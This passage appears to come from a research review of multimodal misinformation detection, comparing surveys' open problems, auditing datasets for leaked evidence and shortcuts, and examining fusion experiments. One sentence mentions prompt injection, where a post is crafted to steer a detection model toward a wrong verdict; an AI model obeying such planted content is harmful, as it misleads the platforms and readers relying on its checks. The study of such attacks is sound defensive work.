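On language coverage, Akhtar and colleagues point to their table of 36 datasets for the verdict stage. Of the 31 with a language label, 25 are in English only. The gap is smaller at the earlier stage of claim detection, where nine of the 16 datasets include a language other than English, such as Hindi, Portuguese or Chinese. A system might therefore learn to pick out claims worth checking in some languages without being able to check them.

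They also cite a 2021 study by Liu and others as evidence that models trained and tested only in English miss concepts and images common in other cultures. They add that people take pictures from foreign-language newspapers and present them out of context to English readers. If the 2014 flood photograph had appeared only in a Polish newspaper, a reverse image search could still find it, but the system would have to read Polish to learn the date.

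### Why some lists name fusion and others name evidence

Researchers who treat the task as classification study how to combine the signals in a post. Abdali and colleagues criticize most models for simply concatenating them, which means placing the numbers that represent the image and the numbers that represent the text end to end. If each modality has 500 numbers, the classifier receives a list of 1,000 with no indication of which parts of the image relate to which words. They argue that such a list contains a lot of irrelevant information, but they cite no test that measures how much this hurts performance.

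Alam and colleagues cite work on propaganda techniques in memes in which VisualBERT, a model that learns from text and images jointly, improved on an image-only model by 19 per cent and on a text-only model by 11 per cent. This is decent evidence that joint training helps, but weaker evidence about misinformation, because a meme can use a propaganda technique without saying anything false, and the model didn't have to check any facts. Alam and colleagues add that such models handle only text and images, while the content that needs checking may also include speech, video and a record of how it spread.

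Researchers who treat the task as fact-checking start from the claim. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a doctored picture of Donald Trump's arrest. Correctly labeling the picture as manipulated does not settle whether police arrested the former president in one of the cases against him. A system has to extract that claim before it can look for evidence. According to the survey, claim extraction efforts in 2023 only read the text in images and transcribed speech. A system limited to those methods would miss the flood post's implied claim.

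Evidence is especially hard to find for audio and video. Reverse image search engines need a still picture, so the checker has to take a screenshot of the right frame, and someone who wants to avoid detection can make that very difficult. Akhtar and colleagues draw here on Silverman's 2013 account of how fact-checkers work, which is good evidence of the practical obstacles at the time, but not of how well an automated system would do. Alam and colleagues warn that systems that depend on a store of existing knowledge, such as Wikipedia, may fail on a new subject, as COVID-19 once was. They suggest a shared collection of claims that people have already checked, since politicians often repeat themselves.

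Akhtar and colleagues call out-of-context images one of the most common and easiest forms of multimodal misinformation, but the five challenges do not include them. The omission follows from the survey's starting point, a pipeline in which "out of context" is one of the answers a system can give at the last stage and the difficulty lies in the stages before it. A system that has extracted the right claim from the flood post and found the 2014 story has little left to do.

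Abdali and colleagues see the mismatch between modalities as the central gap. They say detectors use only "a handful of trivial clues", such as the similarity of text and image, and they call for subtler ones. Subtler clues could help with a post that contradicts itself, such as a report of a violent storm illustrated with a calm sea, but the flood post has no such contradiction. Which agenda would catch more misinformation depends on how common each kind of post is, and neither survey estimates that.

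Ai and colleagues start from a large model that takes in the whole post, and most of the problems they list concern how that model behaves. Combining the modalities is no longer on the list, and they describe shallow fusion as a weakness of early methods. They mention in their introduction, though, that models trained on images and text are poor at handling negation, spatial relations, and which attribute belongs to which object. A model that handles negation poorly could accept a photograph of a flooded street under the caption "our street did not flood".

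### The two problems on every list

All four surveys list explaining a verdict and handling unfamiliar material as unresolved problems. Both have changed over time.

Abdali and colleagues wanted a detector to show which region of a picture, or which inconsistency, led to its decision. Some systems attempted this by masking, or hiding parts of the input to find out which ones matter, which Abdali and colleagues described as trial and error. Alam and colleagues wanted researchers to explain the model as well as its predictions, and noted a shortage of datasets that pair disinformation with an explanation and the corresponding true information.

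In 2023, Akhtar and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet developed written justifications for multimodal claims that non-technical readers could follow. This is a little too strong, since they also describe MOCHEG, a dataset that includes written justifications. They object that MOCHEG takes its evidence from pages cited in published fact-checks and its justifications from the fact-checks themselves. A system checking a new claim has no published fact-check to work from.

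Vision-language models readily write explanations, but Ai and colleagues question whether those explanations are based on evidence. They argue that current models rely on features that usually accompany fake news, when they should look for evidence that proves a particular claim false. A model might treat a low-resolution picture or the word "shocking" as a sign of fakery because fakes in its training data often had them. Surface cues like these, which predict the label without any checking, are called shortcuts. Ai and colleagues explain how shortcuts could arise but do not measure how much current models rely on them.

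They propose a test for it called counterfactual consistency, in which a tester changes one feature of a post at a time and checks the verdict. The verdict should stay the same if the flood caption appears in a different font, but change from fake to real if a real photograph of the 2022 flood replaces the old one. They also suggest dividing the training data into groups by country, platform or period, and discouraging the model from using any cue that predicts the label in some groups but not in others. For example, if protest pictures accompany mostly false stories in one country's data and mostly true ones in another's, the model would learn to ignore the pictures.

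Later surveys give better evidence that detectors do worse on unfamiliar material. Alam and colleagues say, for example, that a model trained on Indian politics may do badly on American health news. Abdali and colleagues reason that most models learn features of a particular event, such as an election, and so fail on the next one. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Ricker and others, in which detectors built for pictures from GANs (generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator) lost about 15 per cent of their performance on average when tested on pictures from newer diffusion models. Ai and colleagues report that the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 83.3 to 64.4 per cent on DriftBench, a benchmark that uses generative AI to vary the style and content of news items.

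The first result concerns the traces that a generator leaves in a picture, while the second concerns a model's judgement of whole news items. The suggested remedies also differ. Akhtar and colleagues suggest searching for the original of a manipulated picture, because a search does not depend on the editing tool. Ai and colleagues suggest training on realistic attacks. One of their examples, a real photograph of a flood paired with a claim about a different place, is almost the same as the flood post. They also want a model to estimate its own uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to a person.

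### What appeared, what disappeared and what stayed under another name

The earlier lists mostly describe vision-language models as promising. Abdali and colleagues, in a revised survey published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024, recommend foundation models (large general-purpose models of this kind) as an opportunity for the field. Two years later, much of the list by Ai and colleagues is about the faults of such models.

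Hallucination is the clearest addition. Early detectors returned only a label, so they could not invent details. A vision-language model asked about the flood post might report a poster dated 2022 in a shop window that has no poster, then use it to support the caption. Ai and colleagues recommend reducing hallucination while the model is answering, which avoids retraining. One method they describe, Instruction Contrastive Decoding, contrasts faithful and unfaithful ways of continuing an answer and suppresses continuations based more on language patterns than on the picture. They call the problem underexplored in fake news detection and give no figure for how often it occurs.

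They also call for models that use background knowledge when reasoning, such as how long events usually take or what is physically possible. Their main evidence is WisdoM, a system built for sentiment analysis (judging the feeling a post expresses) that improved results by generating relevant context for each item. Context that helps a model recognise sarcasm may not help it with fact-checking tasks such as dating a photograph.

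An older survey and the newest one both list heavy computation as a problem, for nearly opposite reasons. Abdali and colleagues worried about systems that need another deep network for each added modality. Ai and colleagues worry about single models with billions of parameters. They say that platforms process millions of multimodal posts a minute and may have less than half a second for each, though they cite no source for these figures.

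They propose a cascade. A small, fast model first clears the obviously harmless posts and catches known fakes, which they say could settle more than 80 per cent of traffic. Specialised checkers then take the unclear cases, and the large model handles only the few that remain. Suppose the small model uses one unit of computing per post and the large one uses 100. Running the large model on 100 posts would take 10,000 units. If the small model ran on all 100 and settled 80, and the large model took the other 20, the total would be 2,100. The saving is worthwhile only if the small model is right about the 80, and it might wrongly clear a post like the flood post as harmless.

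Surveys still list deliberate evasion as unresolved, but with new methods. Abdali and colleagues describe an attacker who probes a detector to find its weaknesses. Ai and colleagues add prompt injection, in which someone designs a post to steer the model towards the wrong conclusion.

Several of Alam and colleagues' concerns are missing from the later lists. They wanted systems to judge harm as well as falsehood, and to use readers' replies, the credibility of authors and signs of coordination between accounts. They noted that such signals are scarce at first, when few people have reacted to a post, and become more informative as it spreads. The later lists include no explanation for these omissions. No list after Abdali and colleagues' mentions coarse labels as a problem, and no other list covers claim extraction.

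Ai and colleagues list reasoning about time among the remaining technical challenges in their abstract. Their introduction promises separate sections on challenges and future directions, but the survey has only the one on future directions. That section has no heading for time and discusses it mainly in connection with a possible component of the cascade, a checker for claims about recent events. It has no headings for cross-modal bias or data scarcity either, which the introduction also names as open problems.

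A problem that drops off the lists has not necessarily been solved. No two of the four lists share an author, so differences between 2022 and 2026 may reflect each group's interests as much as the field's progress. Some of the older problems still seem to be active topics, since the literature that Cai and colleagues reviewed in 2026 includes papers on adapting detectors as news changes, detecting unseen fake news, and using large language models to make up for scarce multilingual data.

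## Audits of the datasets

Most of what the surveys report about datasets comes from the creators' own papers, whereas an audit measures the contents of the files directly. The broadest audit in this field is the June 2026 survey by Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues, who catalogued 39 datasets from 32 papers and measured the contents of eleven that they could download. Other researchers have examined a few datasets more closely, by reading samples or by training models on only part of each post.

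### What the 39 datasets contain

Only 13 of the 39 datasets supply evidence with their claims. The other 26 contain only claims, usually a picture with a caption. Of all 39, 64 per cent have labels for factuality and 41 per cent for cross-modal inconsistency. Fourteen of the 26 claim-only datasets have factuality labels, so a model trained on them has to predict factuality from the post itself unless the researchers add a search for evidence.

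The datasets range from 263 samples to 2.8 million, but size is a poor guide to variety. All of those with around a million samples or more contain machine-made items, except r/Fakeddit. CHASMA's roughly two million samples are recombinations of 145,891 captions and about 1.26 million photographs.

Thirty-four of the datasets (87 per cent) use a single language, and 33 (85 per cent) include English. According to the auditors' list, 28 are in English only. Two other single-language datasets are in Italian, and there is one each in Chinese, French, German and Spanish. Four of these six cover only one topic each. Both Italian datasets are about the war in Ukraine, the French one is about the 2022 presidential election, and the Spanish one has 300 items on Chile's constitutional process.

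The five multilingual datasets have a similar problem, since two cover only the Israel-Hamas war that began in 2023 and a third covers only COVID-19. A good multilingual score on one of these three might reflect familiarity with a single news story. Akhtar and colleagues found in 2023 that most verdict datasets were in English only. Their list shares many datasets with the newer one, so the newer count is mostly an update of theirs.

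### Where the labels come from

Datasets with evidence mostly rely on fact-checking sites or human annotators to label which posts are false, while most claim-only datasets use an automatic method. A few datasets label posts by the reputation of their source.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are the most careful labels, but they need a lot of tidying. Yao, Shah and colleagues (2022) collected claims from the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact for the MOCHEG dataset, which they describe in *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation*. They found more than 75 different verdicts, partly because the sites had changed their labels over the years. They mapped 68 of these onto "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and dropped claims with any other verdict, as well as claims for which they could not download any evidence or the journalists' ruling. Using three labels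 makes scoring easier but loses the journalists' finer distinctions.

Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that look false, which leaves a shortage of true ones. Zlatkova, Nakov and Koychev (2019), in *Fact-Checking Meets Fauxtography*, gathered 838 claims about images from Snopes, of which 641 were false and 197 true. To balance them, they added 395 true captioned photographs from Reuters' Pictures of the Year. They worried that a model might learn to recognise Reuters and call everything from it true, so they tested their classifier with and without the Reuters photographs. It was 80.1 per cent accurate with them and 63.2 per cent accurate on Snopes items alone, where guessing would give 50 per cent in both tests. Most of the 17-point gain probably came from recognising the source, which would not help the classifier judge a new post of unknown origin.

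Labelling posts by their source's reputation takes much less work. r/Fakeddit labels posts by the Reddit forum they appeared in and relies on the forums' moderators to keep out anything that does not belong. In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) examined 300 random samples from the dataset. They judged that the picture and text misinformed together in about 14 per cent. In about 45 per cent, the misinformation was in only one of the two, usually an edited picture. Most of the rest were memes, visual jokes and other things that people would not normally call misinformation. They describe this as a rough estimate, but even if it is some way off, a detector could score well on r/Fakeddit mainly by recognising jokes and photo edits.

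Automatic construction reduces the cost of building a dataset. NewsCLIPpings, for example, pairs real news photographs with captions from other stories. CHASMA, made by Papadopoulos and colleagues, uses CLIP to match real news photographs with misleading Reddit captions. They read 100 of the resulting pairs and accepted 73 as multimodal misinformation. In another 12, only the image or only the caption carried the misinformation, and nine were unclear. The remaining six were accidentally true, such as a picture of firefighters near a fire with a caption about firemen battling a blaze. Because CHASMA labels such pairs as misinformation, a checker that correctly judged them true would be marked wrong. Half of CHASMA consists of true pairs, so if the sample is typical, these labelling errors would limit a perfect checker's accuracy to about 97 per cent.

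In *Factify 2*, Suryavardan, Mishra and colleagues (2023) used several methods to build Factify2, a dataset of 50,000 claims, each paired with a document. They collected tweets from four news organisations in the United States and India and compared the wording with a language model. If two tweets were similar enough, the researchers treated them as reporting the same story, paired one tweet as the claim with the article behind the other as the document, and labelled the pair "support". If the tweets were about different stories but shared several words, the label was "insufficient". Any mistake by the language model in judging similarity therefore led to a wrong label.

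They also added articles from satirical websites and labeled them "support", because a satirical article agrees with its own headline. The label is correct for their task, which is only to decide whether the document backs the claim. But a developer who took "support" to mean "true" would be training a system to classify satire as true.

### Leaked evidence

Leaked evidence already contains the verdict, usually because it is a published fact-check. Factify2 has a lot of it under its remaining label, "refute". Suryavardan and colleagues took most of these claims from fact-checking sites and used the article debunking each claim as its document. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Factify data, in which the claim is that Microsoft bought Sony for $121 billion and the document is a fact-check by BOOM that traces the story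 to a prank on a Spanish website.

A model can label this pair correctly just by detecting that the document reads like a fact-check, without comparing it with the claim, because documents with the other labels are mostly ordinary news stories. The results of a 2023 competition on Factify2 suggest that models did something like this. *Findings of Factify 2* (Suryavardan, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for the winning team and for the paper's own simple baseline. The table shows these scores beside the auditors' measurements of text length.

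| Label | Average claim, characters | Average document, characters | Baseline F1 | Winner F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, images match | 193 | 12,348 | 82.7 | 91.4 |
| Support, images differ | 187 | 10,462 | 50.0 | 82.8 |
| Insufficient, images match | 191 | 5,943 | 75.9 | 89.2 |
| Insufficient, images differ | 191 | 5,281 | 80.2 | 85.2 |
| Refute | 109 | 2,349 | 98.8 | 100 |

Four of the nine teams scored 100 on "refute", and four others scored above 98. The baseline scored 98.8 on it but only 65 overall. Suryavardan and colleagues suggest the same cause, that articles on fact-checking sites differ in style from formal news. The teams did much worse at comparing two pieces of ordinary news. Every team got the same pair wrong, in which the claim and document were both about schools reopening, but in different places.

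The class scores in the table seem to be calculated more generously than the overall score. The winner's five class scores average 89.7, but its overall score was 81.8, even though the classes are the same size. In the class scores, the organisers probably gave systems credit for correctly saying that an item did *not* belong to a class. This does not affect the result for "refute", because a score of 100 means there were no mistakes under either method.

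To see how common leaks are, Chrysidis and colleagues trained a classifier on 91,632 articles to distinguish fact-checks, credible news and unreliable news, then ran it on the evidence in several datasets. It classed 95 per cent of Factify's "refute" documents as fact-checks, against 6.4 per cent of its other documents. They do not say clearly which of Factify's two editions they used, but both took "refute" material from fact-checking sites. The classifier also classed as fact-checks 14.1 per cent of the web pages that other researchers had gathered for NewsCLIPpings.

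These figures are estimates, and the small ones are unreliable. In its own test, the classifier correctly labelled 89 per cent of full articles but only 79.5 per cent of headlines, and the NewsCLIPpings evidence consists of headlines. Classification errors could account for a good part of a 14 per cent share, but not for the gap between 95 and 6.4 per cent.

MOCHEG is harder to judge because its evidence has been described in two ways. The classifier put 83.6 per cent of MOCHEG's evidence snippets in the fact-check class, and Chrysidis and colleagues describe these as highlighted passages from fact-checking articles. Yao and colleagues describe their evidence as paragraphs from outside articles that the journalists had cited. If the second description is right, many snippets may not state a verdict, and the leak is milder. A professional has still found the relevant paragraph, though, which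 is often the hard part of a check.

Leaked evidence makes a dataset unreliable for estimating how well a system will do on a new post that nobody has checked. A platform that wants to catch repeats of a known falsehood, however, should look for existing fact-checks. If someone had already published an article on the flood post, the platform's system should find it.

Deleting the original fact-check is not enough to remove leaks, because other organisations may have checked the same claim and newspapers may have repeated the verdict. Zlatkova and colleagues removed pages from known fact-checking sites before training, but some verdict information still got through, and the features their model relied on included the word "fake" in the headlines of trustworthy outlets and the image tag "hoax".

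Automatic filters can also remove too much. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) describes a filter that looked for fact-checkers' web addresses and telltale wording. It often flagged fact-checks of a different claim, such as one about HIV-infected oranges when the claim was about chocolate eggs. It also flagged articles that merely complained about fake news.

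A newer method filters sources by date. For a small set of recent claims, *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) allowed only sources published before the fact-check and excluded fact-checking organisations. This is close to the position of the first journalist to check a claim. The method depends on accurate dates, and Chrysidis and colleagues warn that the dates Google Search gives are not always right.

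### Shortcuts in length, topic and similarity

Factify2's "refute" claims would stand out even without leaked evidence. They average 109 characters, compared with about 190 for the other labels, and almost none contains a web link, whereas "support" claims have many links and mentions of other users. Models could use all of these differences as shortcuts. At least two teams in the competition, including the winner, gave their models text length as an input.

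Researchers cannot tell from the scores how much of the success on "refute" came from claim length and how much from leaked evidence, because both flaws occur in the same items. Length alone would not produce a perfect score, because "refute" claims range from 5 to 712 characters, so many of them must be as long as claims with other labels.

The gap is much wider in FineFake, a 2024 collection of about 17,000 posts and articles. Its fake items average 488 characters and its real ones 2,446. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues call length a strong predictor of the label in FineFake. This is plausible but not proven, because they did not train a model on length alone. Some items also run to 100,000 characters, so a few very long articles could raise an average a lot. They also found marked differences in length in Fauxtography, the dataset Zlatkova and colleagues built, and in two COVID-19 datasets,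 CovID I and CovID II.

Models can also use subject matter as a shortcut. In r/Fakeddit, posts from a forum for edited pictures are almost all fake, and posts from a forum called "mildlyinteresting" are almost all true. A model could do well by learning what each forum's posts look like. In FineFake, most items about politics and society are fake, while items about business and conflict are split evenly between true and fake.

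The auditors then used CLIP to measure the similarity between text and image in six datasets. Low similarity was not a consistent sign of misinformation. In r/Fakeddit, true posts scored about five points higher on average than fake ones, but in CovID I and CovID II the fake posts scored higher. FineFake and ReCOVery showed little difference between true and fake posts.

A detector that learned from r/Fakeddit that a poor match between image and text suggests a fake would therefore be misled on the COVID-19 datasets. The result is also a problem for the weighted sum that Ai and colleagues proposed, in which a mismatch always adds to suspicion. The COVID-19 result makes sense if people who spread false stories choose pictures to fit, while real news stories often carry stock photographs. But Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues measured only the scores and did not investigate why the datasets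 differ.

### Datasets that one modality can solve

A dataset has unimodal bias if a model can solve it using only one modality, even though the task is supposed to need both. The usual test is to train one version of a model on pictures only, one on text only and one on both. If a single-modality version scores highest, the dataset is a poor test of whether a model can combine the two.

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran this test on two widely used datasets. The first, which they call VMU-Twitter, consists of tweets with pictures, many of them edited. A model given only the pictures was 83.7 per cent accurate, better than their versions given both pictures and text (79.7 and 80.5) and slightly better than the best published multimodal model (83.1). One reason is that the training data has only 410 pictures for more than 16,000 tweets, so pictures repeat and a model can memorize them. When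 they gave their multimodal model one picture with three different captions, it labelled all three pairs true.

They also found that three earlier papers had apparently used the test data to choose their models' settings, which inflates scores. When they corrected for this in their own model, its picture-only version fell to 81.0 per cent but still beat the versions that used both modalities, which scored about 77 per cent.

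The second dataset was COSMOS, whose test portion has 850 true captions from news sites and 850 false ones from Snopes. The best text-only model reached 72.6 per cent, while two multimodal models with the same training data reached 66.9 and 61.8. This is partly because many of the posts can be checked from their text alone. In a sample of 200, about 41 per cent had a picture that merely decorated a written claim, as when a post says that dead people turned up to vote and adds a picture on the general theme.

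VERITE is their attempt at a dataset without this bias. They started from 338 fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters about pictures with false captions. For each, they took the picture, the false caption and the true caption, then searched for a second picture from somewhere else that would seem to fit the true caption. One case is a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge. The true caption places it in Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020, the false one dates the collapse to 2022, during the Russia-Ukraine war, and the second picture shows a collapsed bridge in Chile.

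This produced 338 true pairs, 338 "miscaptioned" pairs (real picture, false caption) and 324 "out-of-context" pairs (true caption, wrong picture). The flood post would be in the last group. Each original picture and nearly every true caption appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, which they call modality balancing. They also removed words such as "allegedly" from the captions and rewrote the false ones to resemble the true ones in grammar, so that style would not reveal which captions were false.

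Balancing limits the accuracy a model can reach using one modality. A model that reads only captions cannot tell a true pair from an out-of-context one, because both have the same caption. If it recognised every false caption and called every other pair true, it would get the 338 miscaptioned and 338 true pairs right, or 67.6 per cent. By the same reasoning, a picture-only model that recognised every wrong picture would reach 66.2 per cent. In practice, no text-only model did better than 43.7 per cent and no picture-only model did better than 37.5 per cent. Always answering "true" would give 33.8 per cent.

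The best multimodal model scored 52.1 per cent on VERITE. It correctly labelled 70.7 per cent of the true pairs, 52.2 per cent of the out-of-context pairs and only 33.4 per cent of the miscaptioned ones. This 2023 result is about what one would expect from a fairly small model with no web access, since nothing in the bridge photograph shows whether it dates from 2020 or 2022. With only 1,000 pairs, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about three points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

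Splitting VERITE into separate tests can easily undo its balance. When Papadopoulos and colleagues did this, a text-only model scored 64.8 per cent at telling true pairs from miscaptioned ones, as good as or better than any multimodal version. Adding evidence can also bring back the other flaw. Researchers later gathered web headlines for VERITE, and a classifier trained by Chrysidis and colleagues labelled 35.3 per cent of them as fact-checks. VERITE's captions came from fact-checks, so a search for them tends to find the same articles.

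In *Unveiling Modality Bias* (November 2025), Lin, Liu and colleagues examined how many posts need both modalities. They asked three graduate students to rate 300 samples from r/Fakeddit and 300 from MMFakeBench, a dataset of mostly AI-generated misinformation, on how far the picture alone, the text alone, or only the two together would let them decide.

| Judgement by the annotators | r/Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
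|---|---|---|
| Both modalities needed | 75% | 74% |
| Picture alone is enough | 15% | 13% |
| Text alone is enough | 10% | 13% |

This seems to favour the datasets and to contradict Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found true multimodal misinformation in only 14 per cent of r/Fakeddit samples. But they asked whether the picture and text misinform together, while the other group asked whether a person would want to see both before deciding. Readers might need both to understand a joke that isn't misinformation. The annotators also saw the picture and text together before rating each one, so it is hard to judge what they would have learned from either alone.

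Lin and colleagues report a more important result in their appendix, from models they trained on part of each dataset before their main experiment. A language model that saw only the text and a vision-language model that saw only the pictures each got all 400 held-out items from MMFakeBench right. On r/Fakeddit, the text-only language model scored 95.2 per cent, slightly more than the vision-language model with both modalities (94.6). Although people thought that three quarters of these posts needed both modalities, the models needed only one. The models must have picked up cues that people miss or would not think to use, perhaps traces left by the AI tools that made MMFakeBench.

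They also tried to detect biased items automatically, so that researchers could clean a dataset without reading all of it. Their three methods measure how much each modality contributes to a correct answer, where the model's attention goes, and how the answer changes when parts of the input are altered. A majority vote of the three agreed with the annotators on 79.3 per cent of r/Fakeddit samples and 83.3 per cent of MMFakeBench samples. Labelling every sample "both needed" would agree on about 75 and 74 per cent, so the vote improved on that by only about 4 and 9 points. Replacing a single underlying model lowered the MMFakeBench figure to as little as 60 per cent.

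### Missing files and conflicting sizes

Some of the 39 datasets, including r/Fakeddit, FineFake and MOCHEG, can be downloaded with both text and images. Others, such as VERITE and Factify2, include the text but only links to the images, and these links stop working when a page is moved or deleted. Users have to run code to rebuild CHASMA. ExFaux and COVID5G are not publicly available, and the auditors could not obtain NewsBag even after writing to its creators.

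Five more datasets, including MuMiN and FakeNewsNet, depend on paid access to X, formerly Twitter. Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues left such datasets out of their measurements because, they say, the cost is high even for academic research. Their findings on shortcuts and text length therefore come from the datasets that are easiest to download, and the excluded ones could be better or worse.

Missing items make scores harder to compare, because two teams that download the same dataset a year apart may be testing on different posts. The losses are probably not random, since a debunked video seems more likely to disappear than an ordinary news clip. WarClaim, which points to videos and posts about the Israel-Hamas war, lists 2,773 claims, but the auditors could get only 2,251. In the download of a related dataset, FakeClaim, they found 782 false videos, although its paper reports 389.

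The surveys' conflicting sizes for News400 and MOCHEG are not the only ones, and only some have a clear explanation.

| Dataset | Smaller count | Larger count | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| News400 | 400 | 6,360 | The larger count includes 5,960 altered versions of the 400 real articles |
| MOCHEG | 15,601 | 21,184 | The larger count probably comes from an earlier version |
| Fauxtography | 1,233 | 1,305 | Unknown |

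Papers give two sizes for MOCHEG, 15,601 and 21,184. The published paper gives 15,601 as the number of claims, so the difference doesn't come from counting samples in one place and claims in another. The paper appeared at a conference in July 2023, but a version had been online since May 2022, and Suryavardan and colleagues cited 21,184 in April 2023. The most likely explanation is that Yao and colleagues removed several thousand claims while revising, perhaps those without retrievable evidence, and later writers kept copying the old number. Chrysidis and colleagues still used it in 2024.

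The 1,233 items in Fauxtography are the 838 from Snopes plus the 395 from Reuters. Neither paper explains the other 72. The released files may contain more than the paper describes, as with FakeClaim, but that is a guess. The audit also appears to contain at least one error. It lists 388 different texts and 324 different images for VERITE, but the dataset's design implies 676 and 662.

An experiment can be hard to repeat when a dataset can't be obtained in full or when a study used only part of it. *MEVER* (2026), a paper on a system that checks claims using text and images, reports that its authors could not get the dataset MR2 at its published size despite trying hard. It also notes that Yao and colleagues used a different subset of MOCHEG for each of their three tasks, with only half the claims used for writing explanations. Researchers who ran the same model on the full dataset would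 get a different score and might not know why.

### What a better dataset would need

Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues end with a checklist for people who build datasets. Builders should collect realistic claims and discard trivial or duplicate ones, choose evidence that allows a check without stating the verdict, and document how they assigned the labels. Before release, they should look for patterns in class size, topic, text length and writing style that could predict the label, and make sure that the pictures relate to the text. They should also store the files themselves somewhere stable. A shorter list for users covers much the same checks, to be made before training a model.

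The advice is sensible, but a builder cannot learn from an audit which part of it matters most. Fake items in FineFake are shorter, for example, but that finding does not show how many points a model gains from the difference. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, once on the original texts and once on texts cut to a similar length, and compare the scores on posts from elsewhere. The auditors did not do this and say it would take a separate study. Some flaws may turn out to do little harm, as website-level labels did in the results that Abdali and colleagues reported.

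The result of an audit would also depend on the model used. On the 400 MMFakeBench items where a large language model got every answer right from the text alone, a smaller text-only model trained by Lin and colleagues scored 75.5 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for always answering "fake". A cue that a small model in 2023 could barely use may let a newer one answer every item correctly, so a dataset that passed an audit a few years ago may need another.

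## Experiments on out-of-context images and cross-modal consistency

The audits found that models can solve several supposedly multimodal datasets without comparing the text with the picture. Out-of-context images test that comparison better, because the picture and the text can each be genuine and only the pairing wrong. Akhtar and colleagues note that this task has several names, including image repurposing and cross-modal inconsistency. Most experiments on it test whether a picture and a text fit each other, which is easier to test than whether the picture shows the event that the text describes.

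### How classifiers combine text and image

Some classifiers use hybrid fusion, which combines early and late fusion, for example by giving a final classifier both the joined embeddings and the separate verdicts on text and image. Some models use attention, which weights each part of one input by its relevance to each part of the other. VisualBERT, for instance, passes words and image regions through the same layers, so the word "boat" can draw mainly on the region that contains a boat. Other models are designed to detect discordance between text and image, usually by giving the classifier a direct comparison of their embeddings, such as a similarity score.

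The simplest kind of early fusion, which feeds concatenated image and caption embeddings to a linear classifier, cannot reliably detect a mismatch between the two. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embeddings, so its score is a total for the picture plus a total for the caption. Suppose a flood picture and a beach picture are each posted once with a flood caption and once with a beach caption. The flood caption should raise the score beside one picture and lower it beside the other, but it contributes the same total both times, so the classifier can label at most three of the four posts correctly.

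Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, compared some of these designs in 3,375 experiments. They combined five image encoders (models that turn a picture into an embedding), five text encoders, three kinds of fusion and three small classifiers, giving 225 combinations. The encoders were ready-made and stayed fixed, so training changed only the classifiers. They trained every combination on each of three benchmarks: MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews (a collection for detecting AI-generated news with pictures) and VLDBench (31,339 articles with pictures). They then tested it on the same benchmark, both intact and with the picture or the text removed, and on the other two benchmarks.

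| Design choice | Average gap between best and worst option, in points of macro-precision | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 7.5 | SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP |
| Classifier | 5.3 | Logistic regression and XGBoost, about equal |
| Text encoder | 2.0 | DistilBERT, by a negligible margin |
| Fusion | 1.9 | Early |

In Sharma and Patil's experiments, early fusion had the best average on all three benchmarks. Its overall macro-precision was 76.0 per cent, against 74.2 and 74.1 for two versions of late fusion, and it did better in about 60 per cent of the matched comparisons. The advantage is real but small, and the choice of image encoder mattered nearly four times as much. The older surveys' concern with fusion therefore looks overdone for simple detectors. Sharma and Patil did not test attention between modalities or encoders retrained for the task, and the way of combining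 text and image may matter more in those cases.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that cannot tell whether a caption fits its picture, was the best classifier on MiRAGeNews, with an average macro-precision of 91.7 per cent. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees and can learn how features interact, scored 90.0. Classifiers must therefore be able to score well on MiRAGeNews by using cues within the picture or the text, and traces left by image generators are a likely example. A high score is very weak evidence that a classifier can judge whether a caption and picture are consistent.

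Removing the picture at test time lowered macro-precision by 13.4 points on average, while removing the text lowered it by 4.8. Sharma and Patil conclude that visual evidence is usually harder to replace. The difference may reflect their text encoders more than misinformation itself, because the encoders read at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. VLDBench contains whole articles, and removing the text had the smallest effect there (1.4 points). Lin and colleagues also found that a language model could solve MMFakeBench from the text alone. In addition, a classifier trained on both inputs can do badly without one of them even if the other contains enough information.

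Models tested on a benchmark other than the one they were trained on always scored lower in macro-precision than models trained on the target benchmark, by between 8.3 and 36.3 points. The largest loss was on MiRAGeNews, where models trained on VLDBench scored 52.0 per cent and models trained on MiRAGeNews scored 88.3 per cent. Models trained on MiRAGeNews and tested on VLDBench ranked fake items above real ones slightly less than half the time, which is no better than chance. A developer would not notice these failures from the output, because the models still label every post. Early fusion kept its lead on unfamiliar benchmarks, but by less than one point.

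### Consistency as similarity

Discordance is also the idea behind the consistency score, D, in the weighted sum that Ai and colleagues proposed. For two modalities m and n in a post x, they calculate it as follows:

D(m, n) = 1 − sim(g_m(x_m), g_n(x_n))

Here g_m is the encoder that turns modality m into an embedding. The score for the whole post, D, is the largest value over all pairs of modalities. A post with a picture and a caption has only one pair. The numbers below are invented, and the system flags a post if D is above 0.5.

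| Post | Similarity | D | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 flood photograph with the 2022 flood caption | 0.9 | 0.1 | Passes | Flag |
| True story about a hospital budget with a stock photograph of a stethoscope | 0.3 | 0.7 | Flagged | Pass |

Both results are wrong, and no threshold would correct both, because any threshold low enough to flag the flood post would also flag the hospital story.

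Taking the largest value makes the measure stricter for video. If the similarity is 0.9 between caption and footage, 0.8 between footage and sound, and 0.3 between caption and sound, D is 0.7, which is one minus the lowest similarity. An accurate clip with unrelated background music could therefore fail, but averaging over the pairs might miss a false voice-over.

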